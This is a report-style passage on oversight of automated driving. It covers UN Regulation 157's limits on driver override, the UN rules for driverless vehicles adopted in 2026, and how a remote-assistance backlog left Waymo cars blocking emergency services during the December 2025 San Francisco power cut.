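The regulation's detailed rules limit the driver's ability to override the system, although its introduction states that the driver can do so "at any time". If the driver's input would create an imminent risk of collision, the system may weaken or ignore it. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. The system therefore has some authority over a driver who is steering, as Auto GCAS has over a pilot during a fly-up.

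This is reasonable when a half-awake driver swerves towards a lorry, but dangerous when the driver has seen something the sensors have missed, such as debris falling from the vehicle ahead, and the software blocks the swerve because of a false reading in the next lane. The regulation does not list a signal for this case, so the driver may feel the wheel resist without knowing why. Flight 72's captain had a similar experience with his sidestick. A short vibration and the message "Steering blocked: vehicle on left" would at least give the reason.

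The car must record each time it weakens or ignores the driver's input, along with takeovers, emergency manoeuvres and failures. The recorded times need to be accurate only to within a second, though the order of events must be clear. In the Tempe crash, 1.2 seconds passed between the suppression of braking and the impact. An investigator with only these records could establish the order of events but not whether the driver had time to respond.

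### The rules adopted in 2026

Regulation 157 covers one type of system on one type of road. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted much broader rules for automated driving, including for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of a global technical regulation and a parallel UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The second remains a draft until the end of January 2027 and fails if more than a fifth of the parties object by then, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

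The largest change is in how manufacturers prove that their systems are safe. According to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on fixed tests with a pass mark. A safety case is the same kind of argument as the Have Leash team's assurance case. The new approach suits technology that varies a lot between manufacturers, but it makes the quality of the evidence on takeovers more important. A manufacturer that tests its warnings only on alert volunteers who expect them could make a convincing safety case for a handover that fails when the driver is tired.

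The rules also separate systems that need a fallback user, a person who can take over on request, from those that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes a check that the user is ready before the handover and an automatic fallback if nobody responds. Regulation 157 already includes both. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) argues that the user's role must be clear and that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

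The draft global regulation calls for immediate feedback on whether an attempt to activate the system has succeeded, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Without that feedback, a driver could press the button, wrongly assume the car is steering, and let go of the wheel. The Valkyrie's remote pilot had a related problem with the "autonomy mode" display.

The rules are less clear about people outside the vehicle. According to a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. The proposal would define remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote intervention separately. These functions involve different levels of authority. Someone who only monitors a car needs status signals, while someone who can intervene also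 needs a reliable link and enough time to act. Nobody can decide which requirements apply until the terms are settled.

### Remote assistance in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis rely on remote assistance, a form of approval on escalation. When a car cannot determine with confidence what to do, it can request advice or confirmation from a person. TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* reports that the person receives live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect.

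On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars, which treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The cars sometimes sent a request for confirmation before crossing, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up. As a result, some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

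Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

Waymo says the pause was meant to keep its cars from obstructing emergency vehicles, but some may already have done so by then. Officials told a later city hearing that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. An ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo apologised and told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its responses on the first-responder hotline.

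#### Why the backlog grows so quickly

One assistant can serve many cars because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. During a power cut, many need help at once because every car in the area meets the same problem. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars with 10 assistants, where each request takes 30 seconds, the assistants can together answer 1,200 requests an hour. A car stands still until it gets an answer.

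| Requests per car per hour of driving | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost none | Fewer than 1% |
| 1 | About 9 s | About 1% |
| 2 | About 20 min | 40% |
| 3 | About 30 min | 60% |
| 6 | About 40 min | 80% |

The service works well until requests approach the assistants' limit of 1,200 an hour, then fails abruptly. Doubling the rate from one request per car per hour to two increases the wait from a few seconds to 20 minutes. The queue stops growing only because waiting cars make no new requests. An operator that staffed for an average day, with a comfortable margin, could not tell from its normal response times that it was close to this limit.

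More assistants would help, but an operator would need several times its usual number for an event that might occur once a year. Waymo instead plans to reduce the number of requests. It wrote that it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller and is now adapting them to its current scale. An update gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This replaces thousands of separate approvals with one decision about the whole area. A person can make that decision carefully, but a mistake in it would affect every car at once.

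The update deals with power cuts, but an earthquake, a flood or a failed software release could lead every car to request help with a different problem. The car's default behaviour when nobody answers therefore matters more than the cause of the requests. A Waymo car that waits in its lane at a junction where the traffic lights are out is safe from a collision there, but it may be blocking an ambulance. After a short wait, it could pull over if there is room, or cross slowly under the four-way-stop rule. It should wait less time if it detects a siren.

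Besides the status of each car, the assistants need to know how many cars across the fleet are waiting, how long the oldest request has waited, how many requests share a cause and which cars are blocking a road. If they answer requests in order of arrival, a car outside a fire station can wait behind one in an empty side street. A supervisor who could see the number of waiting cars rising would know to pause the service before most of the fleet was stuck.

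LexisNexis (2025) reports that two safety researchers, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, want operators whose fleets pass a certain size to need additional permits, which would require them to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time. For a permit test, the operator could simulate a request for assistance from every car in a district within ten minutes and measure how long the last one waits.

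The new UN rules could add to the demand for remote staff. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes remote intervention as one option for cars that receive instructions from people such as police officers directing traffic. Police directed traffic at some junctions during the San Francisco power cut. A driverless car that needed a remote person to interpret an officer's signals would have joined the same queue for remote assistance.

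Someone beside the car may be able to help sooner than anyone in the control room. San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the company relies too much on first responders to move its disabled cars. Firefighters should not have to do this routinely, but when a car is blocking a fire engine, they need a way to move it even if nobody answers the hotline.
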